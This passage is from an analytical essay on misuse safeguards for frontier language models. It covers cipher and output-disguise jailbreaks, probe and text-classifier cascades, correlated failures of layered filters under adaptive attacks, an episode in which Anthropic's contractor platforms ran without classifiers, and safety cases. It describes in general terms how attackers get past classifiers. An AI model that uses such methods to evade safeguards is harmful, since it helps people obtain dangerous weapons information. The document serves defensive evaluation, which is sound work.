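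A decoder works very well on encodings that its designers anticipated. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small test in which a classifier caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts without a decoding step and all 100 with one. A developer could run the same kind of decoder on a model's answers, as some researchers do before grading them. This would help when an answer can be decoded on its own, but the decoder couldn't interpret a code agreed on in the prompt without seeing the prompt.

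### Reading the exchange and the model's activations

Cunningham and colleagues introduced their exchange classifier to catch disguises that depend on the prompt. They also expected it to help with reconstruction attacks, because the hidden request often becomes recognizable once the model starts assembling the pieces in its answer. Human attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often as in the older pair of classifiers, although the counts were small. That comparison covered attacks of every kind, so it doesn't show how much the classifier helped against disguised answers.

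Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tried 28 jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests, and 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers to disguise both prompt and answer. They then scored the results with Anthropic's latest deployed exchange classifier. It blocked nearly everything from most of the jailbreaks, but some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time. These results contradict Anthropic's 2025 claim that its improved systems could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method".

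A probe offers a way around the fourth premise because it draws on the guarded model's own processing, and that model must understand a code at least well enough to answer in it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, from testing a probe on prompts in five ciphers before and after the underlying model was fine-tuned. The probe didn't change, but its AUC rose sharply after the fine-tuning, to 98.85%.

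Probes may work even when a user has fine-tuned the model to communicate in cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced a benchmark with seven models fine-tuned to answer harmful questions in cipher and six fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. Some ciphers appeared only in the test set. Probes detected over 99% of the harmful questions, with low to moderate false-positive rates. At every false-positive rate, they detected more than a separate frontier model did, and more than the fine-tuned model did when it checked its own inputs.

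But the benchmark contains no harmless questions in cipher for the models trained to misuse a cipher. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the cipher rather than harmful content, as DecipherGuard's fine-tuned model might. The researchers also warn that a single probe may miss some harmful content, because they found signs of harmfulness in at least 100 independent directions in the model's activations.

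The benchmark omits two more secure ciphers because the model couldn't write harmful answers in them even after fine-tuning. An attacker can use only codes that the guarded model can handle, so more codes will become usable as models improve. Anthropic suggests, as future work, training models themselves to resist requests for disguised answers.

### How much a disguise spoils the answer

Disguising or encoding its output can make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output.

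Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, express such a loss as a share of normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

By this measure, Opus 4 lost about 56% of its accuracy under the first attack and 34% under the second. The real loss was greater, because the questions have four options and guessing would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its above-chance accuracy under the first attack and 49% under the second. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, which is the hardest kind to detect, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by using one.

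Attacks that make a model less accurate are somewhat less worrying when novices use them, because novices can't spot the errors. If a task has ten independent, essential steps and an attack cuts the model's chance of getting each one right to two-thirds of its usual level, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 1.7% of what it would be with an unguarded model.

Some jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy much more than others. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked the answers against the known solutions. One attack reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while others barely reduced it. How often an attack got answers had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find disguises that do less damage than the two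 they measured.

Stronger models may also lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy under their 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. In the ten-step example, losing 7.7% at each step would leave the attacker with about 45% of the chance of success they would have with an unguarded model.

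Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement across three sizes of Llama 3.1. The attacks probably account for much of the difference. In Nikolić and colleagues' most damaging attacks, another model rewrote the question, and a stronger target model can't recover details lost in the rewriting. Most of Zhu and colleagues' attacks were ciphers, which stronger models decode better. In the transcripts they examined, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers (r = 0.79).

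The average loss of 7.7% often understates the effect of disguise, because it includes nine attacks without ciphers, and complex ciphers cause larger losses. Losses were also larger on questions that required reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. All these results come from one family of models and harmless questions, most of which require much less encoded text than a laboratory procedure would.

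The loss of quality therefore hinders some attackers today, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on it. They also tested an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute that leaves the question readable and adds text to mislead the classifier. It got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the guarded models' accuracy by less than 5%, so someone able to run it would have little reason to use a cipher.

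### Measuring evasion and usefulness together

An attack that always gets past the classifier but produces nonsense is harmless, and so is one that would produce excellent answers if the classifier didn't block them all. Reporting the two rates separately doesn't show how often an attacker gets both. If a share e of answers gets past the classifier and a share u is useful, the share that does both lies between these limits:

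e + u − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) ≤ share that does both ≤ the smaller of e and u

If 60% of answers get past the classifier and 50% are useful, anywhere from 10% to 50% could be both useful and missed by the classifier. The low end is realistic if the classifier misses mainly garbled answers, which contain little for it to detect.

Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on 25 harmful requests and accuracy on separate, harmless questions, so their results don't show whether the responses that evaded the classifier were accurate. They also counted any response the classifier didn't block as evasion, whether or not it was useful. With only 25 requests, even a perfect evasion score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%.

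A better test would record, for each harmful request, whether the answer got past every safeguard and how the decoded answer compared with an unguarded model's. Rubric grading comes close, but it may not penalize wrong details. Questions with known answers are better at revealing such errors, so evaluators need both. Similarly, a draft scale Anthropic has proposed for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a lower score for capability gain when only some outputs work and an expert has to pick them out.

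Evaluators should also report the joint result for each attack, because an average can hide one disguise that works almost every time.

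## Whether layered classifiers fail together

A second classifier helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks (5% of 5%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get past both, and the second classifier adds nothing. Evaluators can't tell which case applies from the two miss rates alone.

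### Measuring how far errors coincide

To find out, researchers run both filters on the same attacks and count the outcomes. In this invented example there are 1,000 attacks:

| | Second filter catches | Second filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| First filter catches | 917 | 33 |
| First filter misses | 33 | 17 |

Each filter misses 50 attacks (5%), and both miss 17 (1.7%). The correlation of errors, ρ, condenses such a table into one number. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give the standard formula. If both filters catch a attacks, only the first catches b, only the second catches c and neither catches d, then:

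ρ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here ρ is about 0.31. Independent errors give 0 and identical errors give 1. The same relation also gives the joint miss rate when the filters' own miss rates are p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the filters fail independently, and the second is the excess due to correlation. The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the filters are better. With ρ at 0.1, two filters that each miss 5% miss 0.73% together, about three times the independent rate. If each misses 1%, they miss 0.11% together, eleven times the independent rate.

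A low correlation can also mislead, because ρ can't reach 1 when the miss rates differ. If one filter misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 20%, the highest possible value is 0.20. At that value, the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate is easier to interpret. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten measures of how much classifiers' errors differ, and came to doubt that such measures help much in building good combinations.

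### Why separately built filters make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some hoped to make programs reliable by running several independently written versions and taking the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written independently by programmers at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but tests on which several versions failed were substantially more common than they would have been if the failures were independent.

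One reason layered classifiers may fail together is that some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose two filters each catch all of the easy 90% of attacks and independently miss a random half of the hard 10%. Each filter then misses 5% of all attacks. If their errors were independent across all attacks, both would miss the same attack 0.25% of the time. Instead, both miss a quarter of the hard group, which is 2.5% of all attacks, or ten times as many.

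*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and between more accurate models. One pair, from Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has stated a direct connection between the models. The study used ordinary test questions, not attacks, but its results are a reason to doubt that two text classifiers built from one company's models will fail independently.

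*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often filters that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out miss the same actions. The test included 560 actions that a filter should block. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% by itself, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. That pair therefore missed fewer actions than the two judges together, even though the rules alone missed more than either judge. Nobody was trying to evade the filters in this test, though, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

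### Combining two classifiers

A simple cascade blocks an attack only if both classifiers flag it, unlike the two filters in the opening example. The table compares the two arrangements for invented classifiers that each miss 5% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests.

| The system blocks if | Attacks missed, independent errors | Harmless requests blocked, independent errors | Attacks missed, identical errors | Harmless requests blocked, identical errors |
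|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either classifier flags | 0.25% | 1.99% | 5% | 1% |
| Both classifiers flag | 9.75% | 0.01% | 5% | 1% |

In a simple cascade, independent errors reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. Because there are fewer false alarms, the developer can lower the thresholds to catch more attacks. The first threshold matters most, because the second classifier never checks the attacks that the first one misses.

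### The probe in Anthropic's final system

The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' final system is a probe. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. The new probe performs much better. It reads activations from every layer of the guarded model, and it let more attacks through when the researchers gave it fewer layers. They also made two changes to its training.

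One change was to the smoothing that keeps a single stray score from stopping an answer. During training, the probe's score at each token is the average of the raw scores from the last 16 tokens. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because that requires storing one number instead of 16.

The other change deals with a mismatch between labels and scores. Each training exchange has one label, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Two answers might share a harmless introduction before one turns to weapons and the other to ordinary chemistry. Standard training would push the probe's estimate for that introduction towards 50%, because the label is "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each token by the probe's own smoothed score there, z:

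weight at token t = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

If three tokens score −4, −3 and 2, their weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. The probe then receives almost no penalty for scoring the introduction as harmless, as long as it gives high scores once the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the penalty falls on the highest-scoring token, which is most likely to cause a false alarm. The probe let the most attacks through with neither change and the fewest with both.

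While the guarded model writes, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes an escalation threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

When a system combines the scores of a probe and a text classifier, a confident mistake by one can cancel a correct warning from the other. For example, a probe score of 2 and a text classifier score of 1 give a combined score of 1.55, while a probe score of 2 and a text classifier score of −3 give −0.25. With a blocking threshold of 1, the system would stop only the first exchange. An attacker can also succeed by fooling the probe alone, because the text classifier runs only on exchanges whose probe score reaches the escalation threshold.

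### Evidence from recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers alone and in combination on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, none from people whose exchanges were in the training data. They used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the text classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and a text classifier about a third of that size, all set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked substantially better than using either alone, while combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain.

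The researchers attribute this difference to how similar the classifiers' scores are. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers order the exchanges from least to most suspicious. It was lower between the probe and the larger text classifier than between the two text classifiers, even though the probe was trained on labels produced by another text classifier. Anthropic concludes that the probe and the text classifier each catch attacks that the other can't.

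That is plausible, but a rank correlation covers all the exchanges, and only the misses matter here. Two classifiers could rank most exchanges alike and still miss different attacks. The comparison also doesn't separate independence from accuracy. The probe was more accurate than the smaller text classifier, so it would probably have helped more even if its errors had been just as correlated. The attackers had also probably practiced against text classifiers but not probes, since Anthropic's earlier bounties tested no probes. That would make the probe look better than it would against someone trying to evade it.

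Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights for each pair of classifiers by finding which weights let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself. This biases the comparison in favor of the combinations, because a single classifier has no weights to adjust. The bias is probably small for the probe and the larger text classifier, because the researchers tuned only one number on thousands of exchanges and equal weights did nearly as well.

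Google DeepMind's results also suggest that probes and text classifiers have different weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues compared a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier. On prompts built with existing jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks rewritten as narratives by another model, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. In their cascade, the probe's score settles the case when it is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash raised the error, which can happen only if the probe is right about some cases that Flash gets wrong. But the error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

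Developers have usually added a text classifier because it is more accurate than a probe, but that may be changing. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues reported that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor using Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model. The monitor might still be worth adding. If its errors were independent of the probe's, the two together would miss 1.9% of harmful chunks, compared with 6.9% for the probe alone. If it missed everything the probe missed, it would add only running costs and false alarms.

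### Where the savings come from

Cunningham and colleagues express the cost of each system relative to the older pair of classifiers, which they set at 100.

| System | Relative computation | Traffic reaching the most expensive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | all |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | all |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8 | about 10% |
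| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

The 3.5% is relative to the cost of the older classifiers, which Anthropic says added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Screening accounts for less of the first large reduction in computation than the table suggests. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient text classifier, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. The first stage used a third as much computation per exchange as the second, but it read every exchange, so it accounted for about 77% of the system's computation.

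The first stage accounts for about 77% of the text cascade's compute, and replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the text cascade uses about 0.43 units on average (0.33 for the first stage and 0.10 for the second). The final system uses about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the published figures.

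On the recorded attacks, a cascade with the probe beat the larger text classifier while using a hundredth of the compute. Using that little compute would mean escalating only about 1% of traffic. The production system escalates 5.5%, so it uses about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the text classifier on everything.

### Seven safeguards against attackers who adapt

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards with adaptive attacks instead of recorded ones and distinguished three quantities that are easy to confuse.

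| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior-level co-vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts designed for it | Whether the same forbidden requests get past each safeguard |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Give every safeguard the same prompts | Whether safeguards miss the same inputs |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attack all the safeguards together | How often attacks beat the system in use |

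The formula for the joint miss rate applies only when joint failures are counted per prompt. Two safeguards might both fail on the same forbidden request but miss different prompts for it, each of which the other safeguard would have caught.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, an 8-billion-parameter text classifier that checks both prompts and answers. Two automated attacks tried 100 harmful requests against each safeguard in three independent runs. One was a genetic search, which recombines and alters prompts over many generations, and the other was a language model that reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. Both adapted their prompts to each safeguard.

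| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Check for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

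The genetic search's success rate against the undefended model has a 95% interval of 69% to 79%. Of the six safeguards other than the guard model, five left attack success within that range, so they gave no measurable protection against this attacker. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search. This weakens Anthropic's claim that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output, at least for a simple probe that attackers can test their prompts against.

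The attacker model tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. This difference probably explains why the attacker model was less successful against most safeguards, but it can't explain why it did better than the genetic search against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the attacker model's attempts against the guard model failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard.

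The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but much of this overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Under the genetic search, correlations between pairs of the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same search against the undefended model also correlated, at 0.62 on average. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the overlap. The study found no pair of safeguards whose failures clearly overlapped more than the successes of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard.

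Tests on shared prompts showed that four of the seven safeguards let nearly every adversarial prompt through, so the target model answered as if they were absent. Their errors were almost perfectly correlated simply because they blocked almost none of these prompts.

Attacks succeeded against the combined safeguards more often than the separate tests suggested. On Vicuna, without the guard model, 47% of requests got past every one of the six safeguards in separate tests, but 57% succeeded against the six together. The best of the six alone did only a little worse, with 65% of requests succeeding. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, the separate tests predicted a 1.3% success rate against the six together, and the measured rate was 6.3%. With the guard model included, 2% of requests succeeded on Vicuna, compared with 3% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to show that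 the other six added anything.

The combined safeguards also refused more harmless prompts than expected from testing each one separately. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one of them led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts, but all seven together refused 83. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model responds, so combining them can produce refusals that none causes by itself.

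### How far this applies to production systems

The success rates don't carry over to the largest models or companies' own safeguards, and Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about either. Both target models are small and old, and the harmful requests covered many subjects rather than one narrow domain. Each probe read a single layer and judged only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's probe reads every layer and also monitors the answer. The attackers could check hundreds of candidate prompts against a known safeguard, but a customer of a commercial service usually learns only whether the whole system blocked a request.

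Their warning about calculation does apply, so a company can't assume that layers will protect as well together as their separate results suggest. A low correlation between the layers' errors on old attacks is also weak evidence of how they will perform against an attacker who adapts to every layer. Anthropic's bounty tested the probe and text classifier together, but it turned up only one high-risk vulnerability, far too few to show whether their errors are independent. It would be more informative to count the attacks that each classifier missed, and those that both missed, when attackers targeted the complete system.

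## From test results to protection in use

A classifier prevents a dangerous answer only if the system sends it the conversation, it flags that conversation, and the system acts on the flag in time. The share of attacks stopped is therefore:

share of attacks the classifier reads × detection rate × share of flags acted on in time

Most published tests measure only the detection rate. If that rate is 95% and the other two shares are 99%, the system stops about 93% of attacks. But if an attacker finds a route the classifier doesn't cover, the first share is zero for that attacker, and the detection rate makes no difference.

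### Correct flags that came too late

The software error in Anthropic's bounty on its prototype affected the last of these three shares, because it let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 English words, after a correct flag. If the model would continue an answer where it had stopped, someone could have collected 1,000 tokens in about eight pieces. In a test of the classifier alone, each of those flags would have counted as a success. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teamers need to attack the deployment infrastructure as well as the classifiers.

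Tests on recorded attacks can't reveal such bugs, and they may also use shorter conversations than the product allows. Cunningham and colleagues limited the recorded exchanges in their probe experiments to 20,000 tokens, so those results provide little evidence about attacks that need more text.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed a much larger failure. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic began using blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. But until April 2026, the classifiers checked none of the conversations on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold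 open-ended conversations.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out people with dangerous intentions. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for example as a red teamer.

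None of the usual measurements would have exposed the gap. Cunningham and colleagues measured their refusal rate of 0.05% in December 2025, while the classifiers were off for contractors. The figure can be accurate for the traffic they sampled, but we can't learn anything from it about the contractors' conversations.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent through the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

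This is a small number for 133 million exchanges, and there may have been no misuse. But it includes only transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. If all 62 were harmful and the model detected three-quarters of harmful transcripts, it missed about 21 others. A red-teaming label alone also doesn't rule out misuse, since a malicious person hired as a red teamer would have left similar transcripts.

The discovery led Anthropic to retroactively raise the risk it had reported in February from "very low" to "low", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the August document. This change appears in the part of the document about chemical and biological weapons. In a separate change that got more attention, Anthropic raised its current estimate of the risk from misaligned models, also from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to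 release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the second change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main concern is that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere. In the same document, the company disclosed another route around its safeguards. A few contractors had obtained an API key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk from that incident low. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak.

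Two incidents are too few to estimate how common such routes are, but a company can look for them with little effort. It can regularly send a test question that is known to be forbidden through every route to the model and check that the system blocks and logs it. A weekly check on the contractor platforms would have found the gap within about a week.

### How much a blocked answer reduces the chance of a weapon

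Sharma and colleagues' model of a process with N steps gives a rough estimate of how much harm the classifiers prevent where they do run. It assumes that at each step the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, a figure based on the score of the study's best red teamer, and otherwise gets partial information.

To turn this into a chance of success, suppose that a person with a detailed answer completes a step 95% of the time, and a person with partial information 50% of the time. With an unguarded model, the chance of completing each step is 0.95. With a guarded model it is:

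0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If a process requires N independent steps, the safeguards reduce the chance of completing it by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)^N.

| Steps that need the model's help | Success, unguarded model | Success, guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 46% | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8 times |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 67 times |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |

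Sharma and colleagues conclude that their safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets with a process of many steps by "multiple orders of magnitude". But this estimate depends heavily on the values assumed in the calculation. If partial information were enough to complete a step 80% of the time, the safeguards would reduce that help by a factor of only about 26 over 50 steps.

Independence is the weakest assumption. A universal jailbreak gives an attacker detailed answers at every step, so the successes come together. Let u be the chance that an attacker has one. Then:

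success with a guarded model = u × 0.95^N + (1 − u) × 0.77^N

If 1% of attackers have a universal jailbreak (u = 1%), the reduction over 50 steps drops from about 36,000 times to about 100. The reduction can't exceed 1/u, however many steps there are. In this example, those attackers account for more than 99% of the remaining risk. This is a strong argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic does, but it also means that a figure like 36,000 should come with an estimate of u. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so u may be well above 1% for skilled attackers.

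Attackers can also share what they find. In the bounty on the prototype, no report had passing answers to all ten questions, but every question had passing answers in at least four reports. A group that pooled its methods would therefore have had a passing answer to every question. To pass, an answer needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, though some probably passed because the grading was generous.

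The model also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. If attackers could retry a failed step twice, with the same chance of success each time, the safeguards would reduce the chance of success over 50 steps by less than a factor of two. This estimate understates the safeguards' effect, because an attacker who follows the same incomplete instructions will often fail in the same way.

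Other omissions make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Someone who needs help 50 times gives the company 50 chances to notice the misuse. If each request had an independent 5% chance of leading the company to detect the attacker and close the account, there would be a 92% chance of this happening by the 50th request. Using several accounts would lower that figure.

N should count only the steps for which the attacker needs the model, which may be far fewer than the steps in the whole process. Anthropic argues that long series of interactions raise the risk more than single interactions do. Mowshowitz agrees that this is likely, but he thinks an attacker might be stuck at only one or a few points. That situation is closer to the first row of the table, where the safeguards only about halve the chance of success.

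Large ratios can also mislead because they don't show whether the final probability is acceptable, which depends on its absolute size, the number of people who try and the damage they could do. A person with only partial information at every step would have a 0.5^50 chance of success, or about one in a quadrillion. The guarded model raises that to about two in a million. This is a two-billion-fold increase, calculated in the same way as the safeguards' 36,000-fold reduction.

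### When the text does not reveal intent

It is hard to find out how many people try to misuse a model, because someone who requests forbidden content may mean no harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes abuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including several biology cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the users in the biology cases were scientists. Anthropic claimed only that their use "could support" weapons development.

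*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one of the cases, in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help writing a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. The text of the request is consistent with at least three explanations. The applicant may have wanted to prepare for mutations that could arise naturally, may have been using the application as cover for a weapons program, or may have been honest but produced results that someone else would have misused years later.

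A better classifier can't distinguish malicious users from honest ones who send the same text. If 1% of the people who send a certain text are malicious, 99% of the flags on that text will be on honest people, however accurately the classifier recognizes the content. A company can look for other evidence, such as the user's employer or other requests from the account. If it finds something that is 50 times as common among malicious users as among honest ones, the chance that this user is malicious rises to 34%. That could easily justify refusing to help with a dangerous experiment, but it would be a poor basis for accusing someone, because about two out of three people accused would be innocent.

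The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), by a director of biological policy at the security nonprofit, describes the cases as welcome real evidence in a debate usually based on hypotheticals. It calls Anthropic's detection and disruption of all of them encouraging, and argues that the risks remain manageable because companies and governments invest in safeguards.

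The cases show that people ask for help with worrying research and that Anthropic sometimes notices, but not how often it notices, since a list of disrupted operations leaves out the ones it missed. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases, so their number is weak evidence of how common such requests are.

None of the biology cases involved Fable or the Mythos models, which have the strictest biology safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, but Fable had also been public for less than three months when the period ended, which left less time for anyone to misuse it or for Anthropic to find out.

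### Assembling a case for release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model despite these uncertainties. It can organize the decision around a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks developers to do five things:

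1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they must stop and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the full set of safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red teaming.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Justify why the evidence and the plan are enough.

The second item covers more than classifiers. The institute distinguishes safeguards on the system, safeguards on access to it, and maintenance that keeps the others working. In Anthropic's contractor gap, the classifiers were off, many vendors' screening was inadequate, and the logging that should have revealed the problem was also off. A bounty on the public product would not have tested any of these on the contractor platforms. A plan listing every group with access and the safeguards for each might have prompted someone to check.

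*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through the argument for an imaginary developer. Red teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer uses that estimate to model quantitatively how much the extra effort discourages or delays people who want to cause harm, then compares the resulting risk with a limit. After release, the developer updates the estimate as it learns more about the safeguards, so it can see when it has to respond. This method uses red-teaming results better than assuming a fixed 60% chance per step, because it accounts for attackers who improve and jailbreaks that become public. The model still needs figures for how many people would try and how far they would get, which classifier tests cannot supply.

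Among the sources on Anthropic's classifiers, the company's risk reports come closest to a real example of using test results to judge protection in use. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to publishing one every three to six months. For biological weapons, the August report considers who might attack, what the models can do and how well the classifiers work, then judges the overall risk.

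Mowshowitz reports some of the numbers behind that judgment, for a catastrophe caused by a well-resourced group that develops a new kind of weapon. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that any one such group makes a serious attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The document mentions overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten groups.

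The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate of harm would be uncertain by a factor of hundreds even if evaluators measured a classifier's detection rate to the nearest percentage point. Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low, given how often states have pursued such weapons and how often accidents happen.

### Who checks the case

The best reason to write such cases down is that other people can then find their faults. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* that covers the automation of research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the document did not adequately support this conclusion. The contractor gap is also public because Anthropic put it in a risk report. Mowshowitz disputes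 many of the August document's arguments but is grateful for how much it discloses.

The argument against relying on a developer's promises is that the developer sets the standard, runs the tests, grades the results and decides whether to release the model, and has a commercial interest in the outcome. It can also change the standard. The August document revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and Mowshowitz considers the new version narrower because it covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to disregard the result. GovAI also notes that Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as ambitious and says they are not hard commitments.

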